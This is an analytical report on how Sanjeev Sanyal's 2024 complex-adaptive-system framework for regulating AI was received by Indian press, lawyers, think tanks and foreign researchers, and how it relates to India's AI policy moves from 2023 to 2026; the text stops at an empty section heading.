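# Reception and influence of Sanjeev Sanyal's AI regulation framework in India and abroad

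## The January 2024 paper and what it proposed

In January 2024 Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who advises the Indian prime minister, published a paper on AI regulation with two other Indian authors, Sharma and Dudani. *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* proposes regulating AI much as governments regulate stock markets. Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) argue that nobody can sort AI systems into safe and dangerous ones ahead of time, because the systems interact and change in unpredictable ways. They want the state to put barriers between AI systems, ensure that people can stop them, decide in advance who is responsible for failures, and create a specialist regulator to watch how the systems behave. In November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released national AI guidelines, which raises the question of whether the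 paper influenced them.

Sanyal came to the subject from finance, after more than two decades in international markets that included roles as global strategist and a managing director at Deutsche Bank, according to *Shri Sanjeev Sanyal*, his official biography from the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM). He joined the government in 2017, was principal economic adviser to the finance minister until February 2022, and has since sat on the council with the rank of secretary, the grade of the civil servant who runs a ministry. His co-authors were Pranav Sharma, a consultant on science diplomacy at the Indian National Science Academy, and Chirag Dudani, an assistant consultant at the council.

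EAC-PM is an independent body of economists and other experts that advises the government, especially the prime minister. It can take up questions the prime minister refers to it or choose its own. It has no power to make rules.

Although the council's name is on the cover, the framework is the view of three people, one of them senior, and not a position of the council. The paper is number 26 in a series of working papers. In a disclaimer on its second page, Sanyal and his colleagues take sole responsibility for its facts and opinions and say that neither the council nor the Government of India endorses their accuracy. They mention no request from the prime minister.

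Sanyal had already presented the idea publicly. In *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a Hindustan Times opinion article published on 7 November 2023, Sanyal and Dudani (2023) wrote that assessing AI's risks in advance was unlikely to work and offered the governance of markets as a model. On 23 November, Sanyal told a technology event that India needed an AI equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's securities markets. He said such a regulator should study how AI develops "instead of wasting time predicting where it will go" (Press Trust of India, in Daily Excelsior's *Need SEBI-like regulatory model for artificial intelligence*). He expected regulation to come "reasonably fast" (the same agency report, in Outlook Business' *Need Sebi-Like Regulatory Model For Artificial Intelligence*).

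A version of the paper was public before the January date on its cover. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an Insights on India study page for civil service exam candidates, summarises it in an entry dated 12 December. The final text seems only partly updated. In one passage Sanyal and colleagues still expect the European Union's closing negotiations on its AI law to settle open disputes, and in another they record the political agreement of December 2023.

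### Why the authors reject risk classes

A complex adaptive system has many parts that interact and adjust to one another, so nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts. Ant colonies, brains and cities are standard examples. Sanyal and colleagues argue that AI shares the key qualities of such systems because algorithms respond to their surroundings and to one another, and can change the rules they follow. In their example, a second program selects the settings of a face-recognition model by trying a very large number of variants. If the second program develops in an unexpected direction, the face-recognition model also changes drastically.

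Sanyal and his colleagues argue that small changes in an AI system can have very large effects, which they compare to the butterfly effect in chaos theory. A system that regulators rate as low-risk today may become high-risk if people put it to a new use or its abilities grow. They therefore oppose *ex-ante risk classification*, the practice of sorting AI uses into risk levels before harm occurs and regulating each level differently. They want regulators instead to set boundaries at the start, monitor systems as they run, and correct course.

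That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A regulator who cannot foresee where a technology will be in ten years may still be able to rank its present uses and revise the ranking when they change. Sanyal and colleagues concede that the risk is sometimes obvious, with nuclear weapons as their example. They also rely on risk levels. They want several people to approve "high-risk actions", which someone has to identify beforehand, and in their passage on liability they propose "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level" in order to model the wider system. Most of the text suggests that they object to letting a low rating excuse a system from safeguards. But in their conclusion they go further and call themselves "agnostic to risk assessment", and they never reconcile the two positions.

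Sanyal and colleagues also use the word "system" loosely. At different points they use it for the inside of a single deep-learning model, for many connected AI systems, and for the development of the whole technology over years. A barrier between two programs might stop a fault from spreading, but it would not make AI research more predictable. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer whom the authors thank for his help, objected in *CAS Regulations for AI* that they had overlooked essential features of modern AI.

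Sanyal and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their survey of foreign regimes, which takes up more than a third of the paper. In the United States, they write, the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the Biden administration in July 2023 had no means of enforcement, and the executive order of that October was still largely advisory. Britain left a set of non-statutory principles to its existing sector regulators, and they find these principles too vague to turn into standards. The EU's AI Act has four classes, from unacceptable to minimal risk, and so depends on the kind of forecast they think is impossible. China relies on closed-door bureaucratic control without feedback loops. They consider this design prone to catastrophic failure and give the "likely lab-leak origin" of Covid-19 as an example. The example is weak because the origin of the pandemic remains in dispute, and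 one of the three works they cite for it is a *Science* article about the evidence for an animal market in Wuhan.

### The five proposals

The most far-reaching proposal is for guardrails and partitions. A guardrail is a limit on what an AI system may do, such as a ban on its use in decisions about nuclear weapons. Sanyal and colleagues want technically defined thresholds for each system, which regulators would reassess as performance and circumstances change. A partition is an enforced separation between AI systems, meant to stop a failure in one from spreading to others. Engineers would run each system in a sealed software environment, such as a container or virtual machine, and would separate AI from networks of connected devices. The partitions would apply to every system, whatever its perceived risk.

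Read literally, this rule is severe. Sanyal and his colleagues say they intend to prohibit any "super-connected" AI system, including one that is globally integrated or that runs a process from source to delivery, and they want state policy to discourage an "Internet of Everything". Much commercial software works by calling other software, and they do not say which connections would remain lawful or who would bear the cost of cutting the rest. In their summary, they also call for partition walls inside deep-learning models, but they never explain how an engineer would build one. The only proposal that softens the rule is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products in real conditions under a regulator's supervision.

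To keep humans in control, Sanyal and colleagues would require manual overrides in critical infrastructure, so that a person could halt or redirect an AI system. These would sit at the technical points where intervention is most effective. Several people with the right credentials would have to approve any high-risk action before a system carried it out, with enough redundancy that no single approver becomes a point of failure. Specially trained reviewers at several levels would check the AI's decisions. Developers could also build a ban on certain extreme outcomes into the algorithm. The authors say these controls need not limit automation, but they do not discuss how a person could keep up with a system that acts in milliseconds.

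To improve transparency, Sanyal and colleagues would only "promote" open-source licences for core algorithms, so that outside experts could inspect them, but they would make factsheets compulsory. Each factsheet would follow a uniform format and list a system's data sources, training procedure, performance figures and known limitations, along with a log of changes to its code. They would also require periodic audits of explainability and the development process, starting from an evaluation of cybersecurity. Developers would also have to disclose extreme outcomes.

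Sanyal and his colleagues use the phrase "skin in the game" for their approach to accountability, meaning that those who take a risk stand to lose by it. The law would set out in advance what developers, operators and end-users are each responsible for, and systems would have built-in ways to trace a failure to a person or company. Standard incident reports would follow any malfunction, and investigators would look into the causes. However, they do not address the hardest part, which is how to divide a loss between the company that trains a model and the company that deploys it, and whether a developer who took every reasonable precaution should still pay. This matters more than usual in their scheme because they expect AI to do harm that nobody could have foreseen, and many legal systems limit liability for negligence to foreseeable harm.

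The fifth proposal is a specialist regulator with a broad mandate. It would check in real time whether AI systems stayed within their set boundaries, receive automatic alerts when a system crossed one, and revise its rules in consultation with industry and academia. Sanyal and colleagues would give it a national registry of algorithms, to check compliance, and a register of unforeseen events, to learn from them. In their survey, they describe China's existing state registry of algorithms and criticise the secrecy around it. They do not estimate the staff or computing power that constant monitoring would need.

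### The comparison with financial markets

Sanyal and colleagues point to financial markets as proof that their proposals are feasible. Traders watch prices, news and one another, and change their strategies in response, which moves prices again and sets off further changes. They argue that no regulator can predict the result, yet bodies such as SEBI and the US Securities and Exchange Commission keep markets in working order.

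| Market rule | What it does | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| SEBI | Gives markets a specialist overseer | A specialist AI regulator |
| Circuit breakers | Halt trading when an index crosses a threshold | Control points that halt an AI system |
| Disclosure and regular reporting | Let outsiders see a company's condition | Factsheets, explainability standards and incident reports |
| Financial audits | Check what companies report | Mandatory audits of algorithms and their development |
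| Personal liability for corporate actions | Gives directors something to lose | Predefined liability for developers and operators |
| Margin requirements and exposure limits | Restrain borrowing and speculation | Guardrails on what a system may do |
| Insolvency law | Deals with companies that are no longer viable | An override of last resort |

The comparison works best for the regulator, disclosure, audits and liability, which are ordinary regulatory tools and do not depend on any theory of complexity. It is weaker for the circuit breaker. A stock exchange has a public index and a rule that automatically stops trading when the index moves too far. AI has no equivalent number, and Sanyal and colleagues ask for clear thresholds without saying what to measure. Their closing list of principles also combines "Circuit Breakers/Manual Overrides" in a single entry, although a circuit breaker works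 automatically and an override needs a person to notice the trouble and act in time.

Sanyal and colleagues give no market counterpart for partitions, the most demanding of their proposals, although finance has similar rules, such as laws that separate retail banking from investment banking. They also offer no evidence for their claim that market regulation "has proven effective" through decades of turmoil. The works they cite in that section treat markets as complex systems and do not measure whether a given rule prevented a crash. They acknowledge that nothing in capital markets corresponds to an AI that repeatedly improves itself, so the analogy does not cover the loss of control over such a system, which they count among the chief dangers.

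Sanyal has since extended the comparison. At a conference in New Delhi in June 2026, he again called for regulating AI as a "non-deterministic complex system" and for identifiable people to bear the consequences of failure, according to the news agency ANI's *India's AI Strategy* (2026). He added that the world would eventually need a global architecture for governing AI, comparable to the International Monetary Fund or to SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. In 2024, he and his co-authors had noted the lack of a binding international framework but proposed only measures that a national government could take.

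### The missing chapter on India

The paper contains little about India, even though it came from an Indian advisory body. Sanyal and colleagues devote separate sections to the United States, Britain, the EU, China and the United Nations, but none to Indian law or policy. SEBI is the only Indian regulator in their argument. They do not discuss the Information Technology Act of 2000, the country's main law on digital services, or the data protection act that Parliament passed in August 2023, a few months before they finished writing. They also do not mention MeitY, the ministry that would have had to act on their advice.

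Sanyal and his co-authors do not say whether the new regulator would need an act of Parliament, which ministry it would answer to, or how it would share work with SEBI and the Reserve Bank of India, which already supervise companies that use AI. They propose liability rules without considering how Indian courts would rule under existing law. Anyone turning the five proposals into a bill would have had to settle these questions first. A reader who wanted only a general principle, such as human oversight or incident reporting, could take it from the paper or from any of several foreign documents the authors cite.

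## How the press, lawyers and analysts received the paper

Most Indian writers who covered the paper summarised it. Journalists and exam tutors repeated its five proposals, often in the words of the executive summary, and seldom asked whether the proposals would work. The only detailed critique seems to be a newspaper column by the lawyer Rahul Matthan. Hardly anyone outside India wrote about the paper.

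### News reports and exam guides

Money9, a personal finance outlet, retold a report from the Economic Times, a business daily, and emphasised the dangers of AI. Its article begins with Elon Musk's description of AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes", then quotes Sanyal and his co-authors on "runaway AI", their term for systems that improve themselves until people lose control of them. In the paper, their next sentence refers to "other more substantiated concerns", which implies that they think the runaway scenario has less support than risks such as loss of privacy or damage to critical infrastructure. Money9 left out that qualification and wrote that safeguards should be "foolproof", a standard that the paper's executive summary does not set.

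Money9 also left out the comparison with financial markets. The telecoms trade press mentioned it in one sentence, without judging it. Yet the comparison had already made headlines in November 2023, when Business Standard, another business daily, carried a Press Trust of India report that Sanyal had called for a regulator like SEBI. Money9 quoted no engineer, company or rival official, so its readers learned what the authors wanted but not what it would cost or who might oppose it.

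Reports also differed on whose proposal it was. Money9 named the three authors but wrote that the council "has called for regulation", and did not mention the disclaimer. Insights on India likewise credited the council. Lukmaan IAS, another site for civil service exam candidates, more accurately attributed the framework to Sanyal.

The exam guides probably brought the paper to readers who would not otherwise have read a working paper on AI, some of whom will go on to run government departments. But the guides presented it as a list to memorise. Insights on India put the five proposals in the same entry as the EU's AI law and told candidates that India was moving towards rules based on "a risk-based, user-harm approach". Sanyal and his colleagues reject that approach, but the entry does not mention the conflict.

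### Rahul Matthan's critique

Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal and writes a column for the newspaper Mint. He is apparently the only one of the nine people the authors thank who published an assessment of the paper. His column appeared the month after the paper's release. A version was already public in December 2023, so he may have read a different text from the one dated January 2024.

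In *CAS Regulations for AI*, Matthan calls the paper's central idea of treating AI as a complex adaptive system "refreshingly novel", because governments usually react to the latest harm and so are always behind. He also supports a dedicated expert regulator that could issue directions and amend its rules quickly, provided it had to follow principles in line with India's democratic values. Sanyal and colleagues give their regulator a broad mandate and freedom from "bureaucratic delays", but their section on it contains no such principles and no right of appeal.

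He thinks partitions may be a sound idea but come too late. Developers build AI from shared modules, especially in the lower layers of the software, and do most of their customising near the top. Engineers could still isolate core systems such as weapons and power grids from other networks, he writes, but they would have to build those systems from scratch and lose many of the benefits of existing work.

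This objection confuses where software comes from with what it can reach while it runs. Sanyal and colleagues ask for containers and virtual machines, which isolate a running program. An engineer can put a widely shared model in a container without rewriting it. Matthan's objection is stronger against the larger aim of prohibiting any "globally integrated" AI system, because companies already sell products whose parts call one another across firms and borders. His point about shared modules also exposes a weakness he does not mention. If a thousand companies run copies of one faulty model in separate containers, the copies cannot interfere with one another, but they all have the same fault.

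A container would not stop one AI agent from passing a mistake to another if the two still had to exchange work. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a study for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT-Madras, discusses the related problem of cascading risks from agents.

Matthan argues that it may already be impossible to hold a single person or company responsible for what an AI system does. Developers offer their systems through interfaces that other programs can call. Services such as IFTTT and Zapier let people who cannot write code connect several products.

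Sanyal and colleagues invite this criticism by writing that there should "always be a clear trail" to a responsible entity or individual. But in the same section they want the law to divide responsibility among developers, operators and end-users, and to manage liability within each layer of the technology. That scheme does not require a single responsible party, and a court does not have to know which component failed if the law already specifies who pays. Parliament could, for instance, make the company that sells the finished service liable and let it recover the money from its suppliers. The Zapier example is still a difficulty for their proposal, because a customer who links three services is both an end-user of each and the builder of the combination.

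The paper proposes authentication tokens that would make citizens' dealings with apps traceable when something fails. This might help an investigator reconstruct a chain of events, but it would also create a record of what people do online. The paper lists AI surveillance among the dangers elsewhere but does not discuss this tension.

Matthan also objects to what he calls Sanyal and colleagues' "blind insistence" on human oversight. He argues that people turned to automation partly to escape biased human judgement, and that machines now sense and react too fast for a person to keep up. He is right about speed, and joint approval takes even longer than approval by one person. But "blind" is unfair, because Sanyal and colleagues reserve joint approval for high-risk actions. They would also use automatic alerts and build some prohibitions into the algorithm, neither of which depends on human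 reflexes. Only their multi-level review of AI decisions has no stated limit.

His point about bias is weaker, because a model can learn prejudice from its training data, and replacing a biased official with such a model would not make government decisions fairer. Sanyal and colleagues cite an MIT study in which facial recognition systems made more errors with darker-skinned women.

Matthan's last complaint is that making AI explainable often reduces its performance. He accepts that loss in some circumstances, such as where life or liberty is at stake, but not in radiology. If an AI reads scans far more accurately than a doctor, he sees no reason to give that up for an explanation. But he is talking about detecting a potentially fatal disease, so life is at stake and his own rule favours the explanation. The example also compares AI with a doctor, when it should compare the most accurate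 model available with the most accurate model that a person can explain. He gives no figures for either model.

Sanyal and colleagues do not say they would ban a model that nobody can explain. Many of their proposals, such as a factsheet on training data and known limitations, would not affect accuracy. The compulsory audits might, because they say these "will have to enforce explainability". They do not say what a system must do to pass or whether a hospital could get an exemption. Matthan's objection is serious if failing an audit takes a system off the market, but matters little if auditors only record how well anyone can explain it.

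Sanyal does not seem to have answered Matthan in public, and he did not change his mind. In July 2025, according to Business Today (2025), he again proposed manual overrides, compulsory explainability audits and the separation of AI systems, three of the ideas that Matthan had attacked. In June 2026 he still held that AI is an uncertain, complex system, and the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported him as saying that strict rules alone would not stop its mistakes. Matthan (2025), however, returned to the difficulty of regulating tightly linked products in *Use Assembly Theory to regulate evolving technologies*, and conceded that abstract principles, which he had long favoured, may not be enough.

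### Lawyers and think tanks

In April 2024 the legal news site Bar and Bench published an article by an associate at the law firm NovoJuris Legal. Sandeep G, in *Potential approach for Artificial Intelligence governance in India*, restates the five proposals and then sets them beside earlier Indian documents. He thinks they echo seven principles that he finds in the work of the government's AI task force, the policy body NITI Aayog and MeitY:

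- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- the protection of positive human values

He is right about safety, transparency and accountability. But the five proposals barely address equality and inclusion beyond a line about auditing systems for bias, and nothing on his list resembles a partition. Still, because of the overlap, later officials who wrote about transparency or accountability could draw on several Indian sources besides Sanyal.

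Sandeep G also describes the recommendations of India's telecom regulator, which wanted an independent statutory authority for AI and a risk-based framework close to the EU's. Sanyal also wants a new body but disagrees with the regulator about how it should work. Sandeep G does not point out this disagreement and expects the government to take account of both sets of recommendations. He adds a suggestion missing from the five proposals, that the rules should cover state agencies as well as private companies.

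A law student, Somasundararajan B, was more enthusiastic on TaxGuru, a legal and tax commentary site. He writes that a framework borrowed from financial markets would boost AI regulation "beyond human expectations", though he also calls the paper a baby step. Many of his references match the paper's, and one of his notes still contains the number 89 from its footnotes. He also makes some of the paper's proposals stricter or vaguer than they are. He says the framework mandates open licences for core algorithms, while the paper proposes only to promote them, and he describes the market circuit breaker as a halt "during illegal trading", when it is triggered by large price swings.

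He makes two criticisms of his own. The first is that the framework ignores the water that AI consumes, which he puts at 700,000 litres for training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Adding resource use to the compulsory factsheet could address this, and the criticism does not affect the framework's argument about unpredictability. The second is that national rules cannot contain a technology that anyone can reach online, so the world needs an international body. This criticism is more damaging, because a partition that stops at India's border would not protect Indian users from a failure in a foreign system they depend on.

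Indian think tanks gave the paper little attention. Carnegie Endowment (2024) mentions it as a sign that some people in government wanted more regulation. The Observer Research Foundation, a prominent think tank in New Delhi, published its own framework in June 2024 and did not cite the paper in any of its 68 endnotes.

The omission is striking because the two papers have much in common. In *Moving Horizons*, Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) write that failures can spread through AI systems in a domino effect, that algorithms change as they learn from users, and that auditors should examine them much as they examine company accounts. They also use the phrase "skin in the game", but apply it to countries' unequal stakes in the AI economy. However, they reach the opposite conclusion about risk, arguing that regulators should classify risks by severity and keep revising the classes. They also want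 regulation to escalate from self-regulation to industry bodies, then to government regulators and finally to shutting a system down.

Engineers, AI companies and civil society groups do not seem to have published any detailed response. This matters because engineers were best placed to judge whether partitions inside a deep-learning model make sense, and companies could have estimated the cost of separating their systems.

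### Reception abroad

Major foreign newspapers appear to have ignored the paper. It is listed in at least one international database, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government action on digital technology in many countries. The entry, dated 30 January 2024, makes the paper look more official than it was. It is titled "Adopted Complex Adaptive System Framework for AI Regulation" and gives the responsible body as India's central government, the level as national and the status as "under deliberation".

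The short description underneath is accurate in crediting the council with outlining a framework, but the labels are misleading. Neither the council nor the government had adopted the proposals, and the paper carries a disclaimer. In the database, "adopted" may only mean that somebody has published an outline. But a researcher who used the labels to count India's pending AI rules would include a working paper by three individuals.

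Academics and think tanks abroad were meanwhile applying complexity theory to AI for their own reasons. *Complexity and Global AI Governance* examines whether the theory can lead to specific tools of government, which Sanyal and colleagues had tried to supply. New America, a US think tank, presented it in April 2024 as joint work with Princeton University and Arizona State University. A footnote lists notable existing proposals from a United Nations advisory body, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative, but not the Indian one. All three are plans for international governance, however, so the Indian proposal may have been omitted because it is a national scheme.

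*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes closer to the Indian argument. It also rejects risk-based regulation because that approach assumes control over a non-linear system, and it proposes governing AI as a complex adaptive system. However, it treats every rule as a disturbance that changes how companies and users behave, often unpredictably, so regulators must watch the effects and adjust. Sanyal and colleagues also want their regulator to revise its rules, but they are much surer which rules to start with, and call for partitions for every system and mandatory audits.

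The resemblance does not show that one work drew on the other, because both could have drawn on much older ideas. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), for example, cites literature on adaptive management, in which ecologists and lawyers worked out how to regulate natural systems that nobody can fully predict.

Scholarly citations of the working paper are scarce, and one contains errors. Shukla, Khanna and colleagues (2026) presented a method for mapping how governments, companies, courts and social media users talk about AI in *Multi-Layer Semantic Network Modeling of AI Governance as a Complex Adaptive System*, an abstract for a conference in Singapore in June 2026. They give the working paper's correct title, number and web link, but date it to 2023 and name Sanyal's co-authors as V. Bhaskar and S. K. Mishra instead of Sharma and Dudani.

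The reference is also in the wrong place, attached to a mention of YouTube as a source of data. Shukla and colleagues probably alphabetized their references without renumbering the citations in the text, since the list also includes a study of YouTube comments. They may have meant to cite Sanyal where they write about "adaptive AI regulation", but that would still be a passing mention, as they do not discuss any of his paper's proposals. The conference was in Singapore, but all six authors work at Indian institutions.

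## The paper's place in India's AI policy dispute of 2023 and 2024

When Sanyal and his co-authors published their paper, the Indian government had not decided whether AI needed a law. During 2023, its ministers had proposed regulating AI, ruled it out, and then proposed it again. The paper took a position on regulation but did not mention this dispute.

### The Digital India Act and the promise not to legislate

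On 9 March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, presented plans for a Digital India Act, which The Hindu described as a broad overhaul of the Information Technology Act of 2000. His slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), call for the "definition and regulation" of high-risk AI systems through a framework of legal and institutional quality testing. The tests would cover security weaknesses, algorithmic accountability, and the use of AI to target advertising and moderate content. Digital companies would also have to assess their risks periodically. The proposals had no legal force, and the slides list a draft bill among the steps still to come.

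Much of the plan resembles what Sanyal and colleagues proposed ten months later. In the slides, MeitY calls for transparent algorithms and a law that the government can update quickly, and complains that India has no unified regulatory body for the internet. One planned chapter is titled "Emerging Technologies, Risks and Guard Rails". MeitY was therefore using the word "guardrails" before the paper existed, so the word's appearance in a later Indian document is not a sign of Sanyal's influence.

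MeitY, India's technology ministry, wanted to regulate AI by defining a high-risk class in advance, which Sanyal and his colleagues think cannot work. They directed that criticism at the EU, but it applied equally to their own government's plan.

Four weeks after the presentation, MeitY's senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the lower house of Parliament in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI. According to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*, he acknowledged ethical risks but pointed to voluntary work on standards and good practice. His statement can be reconciled with the slides, since an internet law with a clause on AI is not quite an AI law. The government also remained free to change its mind, but if it had kept to this position, the paper's compulsory audits and liability rules would have had no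 chance of being adopted.

The position lasted about six weeks. On 16 May Vaishnaw said the government was considering a regulatory framework for platforms such as ChatGPT that would cover biased algorithms and copyright, and that it would draft any law with like-minded countries (Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023)). A week later the government was again promising that the Digital India Act would curb high-risk AI, according to OrissaPOST's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023).

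Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay complained that India's position had "swung between extremes". In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he advised against rushing into a comprehensive law because AI's unpredictable development would soon make it out of date. Sanyal and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from that unpredictability.

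### The March 2024 advisories

MeitY next acted on 1 March 2024, within weeks of the paper's release, by issuing an advisory that had little in common with the paper. In *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), MeitY told "intermediaries", the legal term for companies that carry or host other people's content, to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users in India. It also told them to make sure that their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The advisory took effect immediately.

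India's AI advisory came just before national elections and just after Google's chatbot Gemini angered the government with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) links the advisory to both. In *The Many Questions About India’s New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

The advisory's legal force was doubtful. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. The text warns of prosecution, but only for breaches of the Information Technology Act and its rules, which companies already had to obey. The paragraph on permission cites no section of the act. Chandrasekhar added to the confusion when he told the Economic Times, in remarks that Asia Financial repeated, that the advisory was not legally binding but was "the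 future of regulation".

After startups protested, the ministers tried to narrow the advisory without rewriting it. Chandrasekhar posted on X that only large platforms needed permission, and Vaishnaw said the advisory was a request to test models before launch, not a "regulatory framework" (Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*). The exemption for startups appeared only in Chandrasekhar's posts, which are not legal instruments (datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories*).

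MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The law firm JSA compared the two versions in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Warning users that output may be wrong | Required | Kept |
| Report to MeitY within 15 days | Requested | Dropped |
| Labels on possible deepfakes | Identify the first creator | Also identify anyone who alters the content |
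| Unlawful content to keep off platforms | As defined in the Information Technology Act and its rules | Also anything unlawful under other laws |

The second version therefore reduced the burden on companies launching models but in some ways increased it for those running platforms. The 1 March text already addressed "all intermediaries / platforms", so JSA's statement that the second version extended the duties from large platforms to all of them is true only by comparison with Chandrasekhar's posts. JSA also found that the legal basis was still unclear and that nobody had defined "unreliable".

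Prior permission differs from the tools Sanyal and colleagues proposed. It requires an official to judge before release whether a model is reliable enough, which is the kind of forecast they distrust. Partitions and overrides work after release, and a company could have obtained MeitY's permission without building either. MeitY also set out no criteria for granting permission, so the scheme looked more like the closed-door bureaucratic control that Sanyal and colleagues criticise in China.

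Some of the smaller requirements overlap with the paper's proposals. A warning that output may be wrong serves part of the purpose of the paper's factsheets. Deepfake labels and the paper's liability rules both support traceability, but the labels identify who made a piece of content, while Sanyal and colleagues mainly wanted to establish who was responsible when a system failed.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief for a research institute in Singapore, treats MeitY's reversal as proof of the government's "nimbleness and agility". This is generous, because MeitY changed course after two weeks of criticism, before it could have learned much about any model. Sanyal and colleagues also want regulators to correct course, but in response to evidence of how AI systems behave.

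### The IndiaAI Mission

In the same month, the government launched the IndiaAI Mission, with an initial budget of 103 billion rupees ($1.3 billion) over five years. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) write that the mission pays for computing power, foundation models, datasets, worker training, and work on "safe and trustworthy AI". They don't say how much of the money is for safety.

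The Mission is a spending programme and does not itself require companies to do anything. It doesn't conflict with the paper, which proposes rules and has no plan for public investment. The Mission's safety component could in principle fund research on overrides or audits, but that would not make them compulsory.

The government's publicity has focused on computing capacity. In June 2026 it said that the national AI ecosystem had more than 45,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models (webindia123's *As Digital India turns 11, govt bets on AI, semiconductors* (2026)). Sanyal and his colleagues did not suggest it, but publicly funded computing would be a fairly easy place to try partitions, because the state could make isolation a condition of access without passing a law.

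### Carnegie India's interviews

Mohanty and Sahu published their study in November 2024. They interviewed 17 people anonymously, including senior officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and also drew on months of public and private discussions. They found that the government had "oscillated" between leaving AI alone and intervening, which they attribute to internal disagreement. MeitY favoured a "light touch approach", while some factions wanted more regulation. They cite the paper by Sanyal, a member of the prime minister's economic council, as an example of the latter view. They also quote an official involved in AI policy who thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

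This is good evidence that people who follow Indian AI policy closely had noticed the paper, but weaker evidence that Sanyal had allies. The official who wanted MeitY to do more may have wanted stricter rules of any kind, and the study names nobody else in government who saw AI as a complex adaptive system.

Dividing the dispute into light and heavy regulation leaves out a disagreement over method. Mohanty and Sahu report that a risk-based approach was the most popular and had the support of the IT minister, the IT secretary and several large technology companies. Sanyal therefore differed from MeitY's leaders on how to regulate as well as how much. An official who agreed with him that India needed stricter rules could still have preferred the EU's risk classes.

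The study finds broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law "at least for now", that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and that the government should encourage self-regulation. No industry representative interviewed for the study supported a separate AI law. The paper falls outside this consensus because the government would probably need a new act to impose its audits and predefined liability on every AI system.

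The consensus was not complete, however. Elsewhere in the study, Mohanty and Sahu describe two camps among lawyers, one of which wanted a separate law to deal with unintended effects of AI. They do not say how many of the 17 came from each camp, so it is unclear how evenly opinion was divided. They themselves recommend self-regulation for the next six to twelve months.

Several of Mohanty and Sahu's interviewees said that the Indian government lacked the technical expertise, investigative powers and consistent enforcement to apply new AI rules. Sanyal's regulator would need more of all three than most regulators, because it would monitor systems in real time. The paper's other critics mostly missed this practical problem. Mohanty and Sahu do accept a new regulator as one of two ways to improve enforcement, along with giving MeitY more resources.

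### Was the council behind the March advisory?

One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the 1 March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. They do not name the agency or indicate that it was EAC-PM, although their next example of disagreement within the government is Sanyal's paper.

The available evidence suggests that the council was not behind the advisory. MeitY's cyber law group issued it as a continuation of the ministry's December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, and both MeitY ministers defended it publicly. It addressed elections, bias and unlawful content, and its main tool conflicted with Sanyal's argument. If he had drafted it, it would probably have included at least a human override or an audit.

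The only evidence for a link is the timing and Sanyal's earlier public call for regulation. No minister, official document or press report seems to connect him or the council with the advisory. A private conversation is possible, but there is no reason to assume one.

The official's claim is uncertain, because by November 2024 the advisory was an embarrassment and anyone who wanted to protect MeitY had a motive to blame somebody else. If another body did intervene, it could have been one more powerful than an advisory council. Mohanty and Sahu expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to be highly influential in AI policy, though they do not accuse either of writing the advisory.

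### What became of the Digital India Act

The Digital India Act has not become law, and the government does not seem to have published a draft. According to a headline on the government's Digital India website, Chandrasekhar said the draft was ready and would be out soon. Yet Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, still had to rely on the 2023 slides to describe the proposal, because nobody had circulated a draft. By late 2024 MeitY was considering amending the Information Technology Act instead, which would take less time than passing a new law, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

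The old act was still in force in August 2026, when the Home Ministry proposed to change its rules on which police officers may investigate cybercrime (Hindustan Times' *IT Act amendment proposed* (2026)). That month an official said MeitY might soon introduce a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action (Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026)). Such a rule would give future advisories much of the force the March 2024 ones lacked.

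Ministers are again discussing a law specifically for AI. In June 2026, Vaishnaw said that India might need a new legal framework because its IT law predates the technology (Rediff, *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, agreed in July that "we may need to make a new law" but gave no date (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026).

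On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

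## Whether the paper shaped Indian policy in 2025 and 2026

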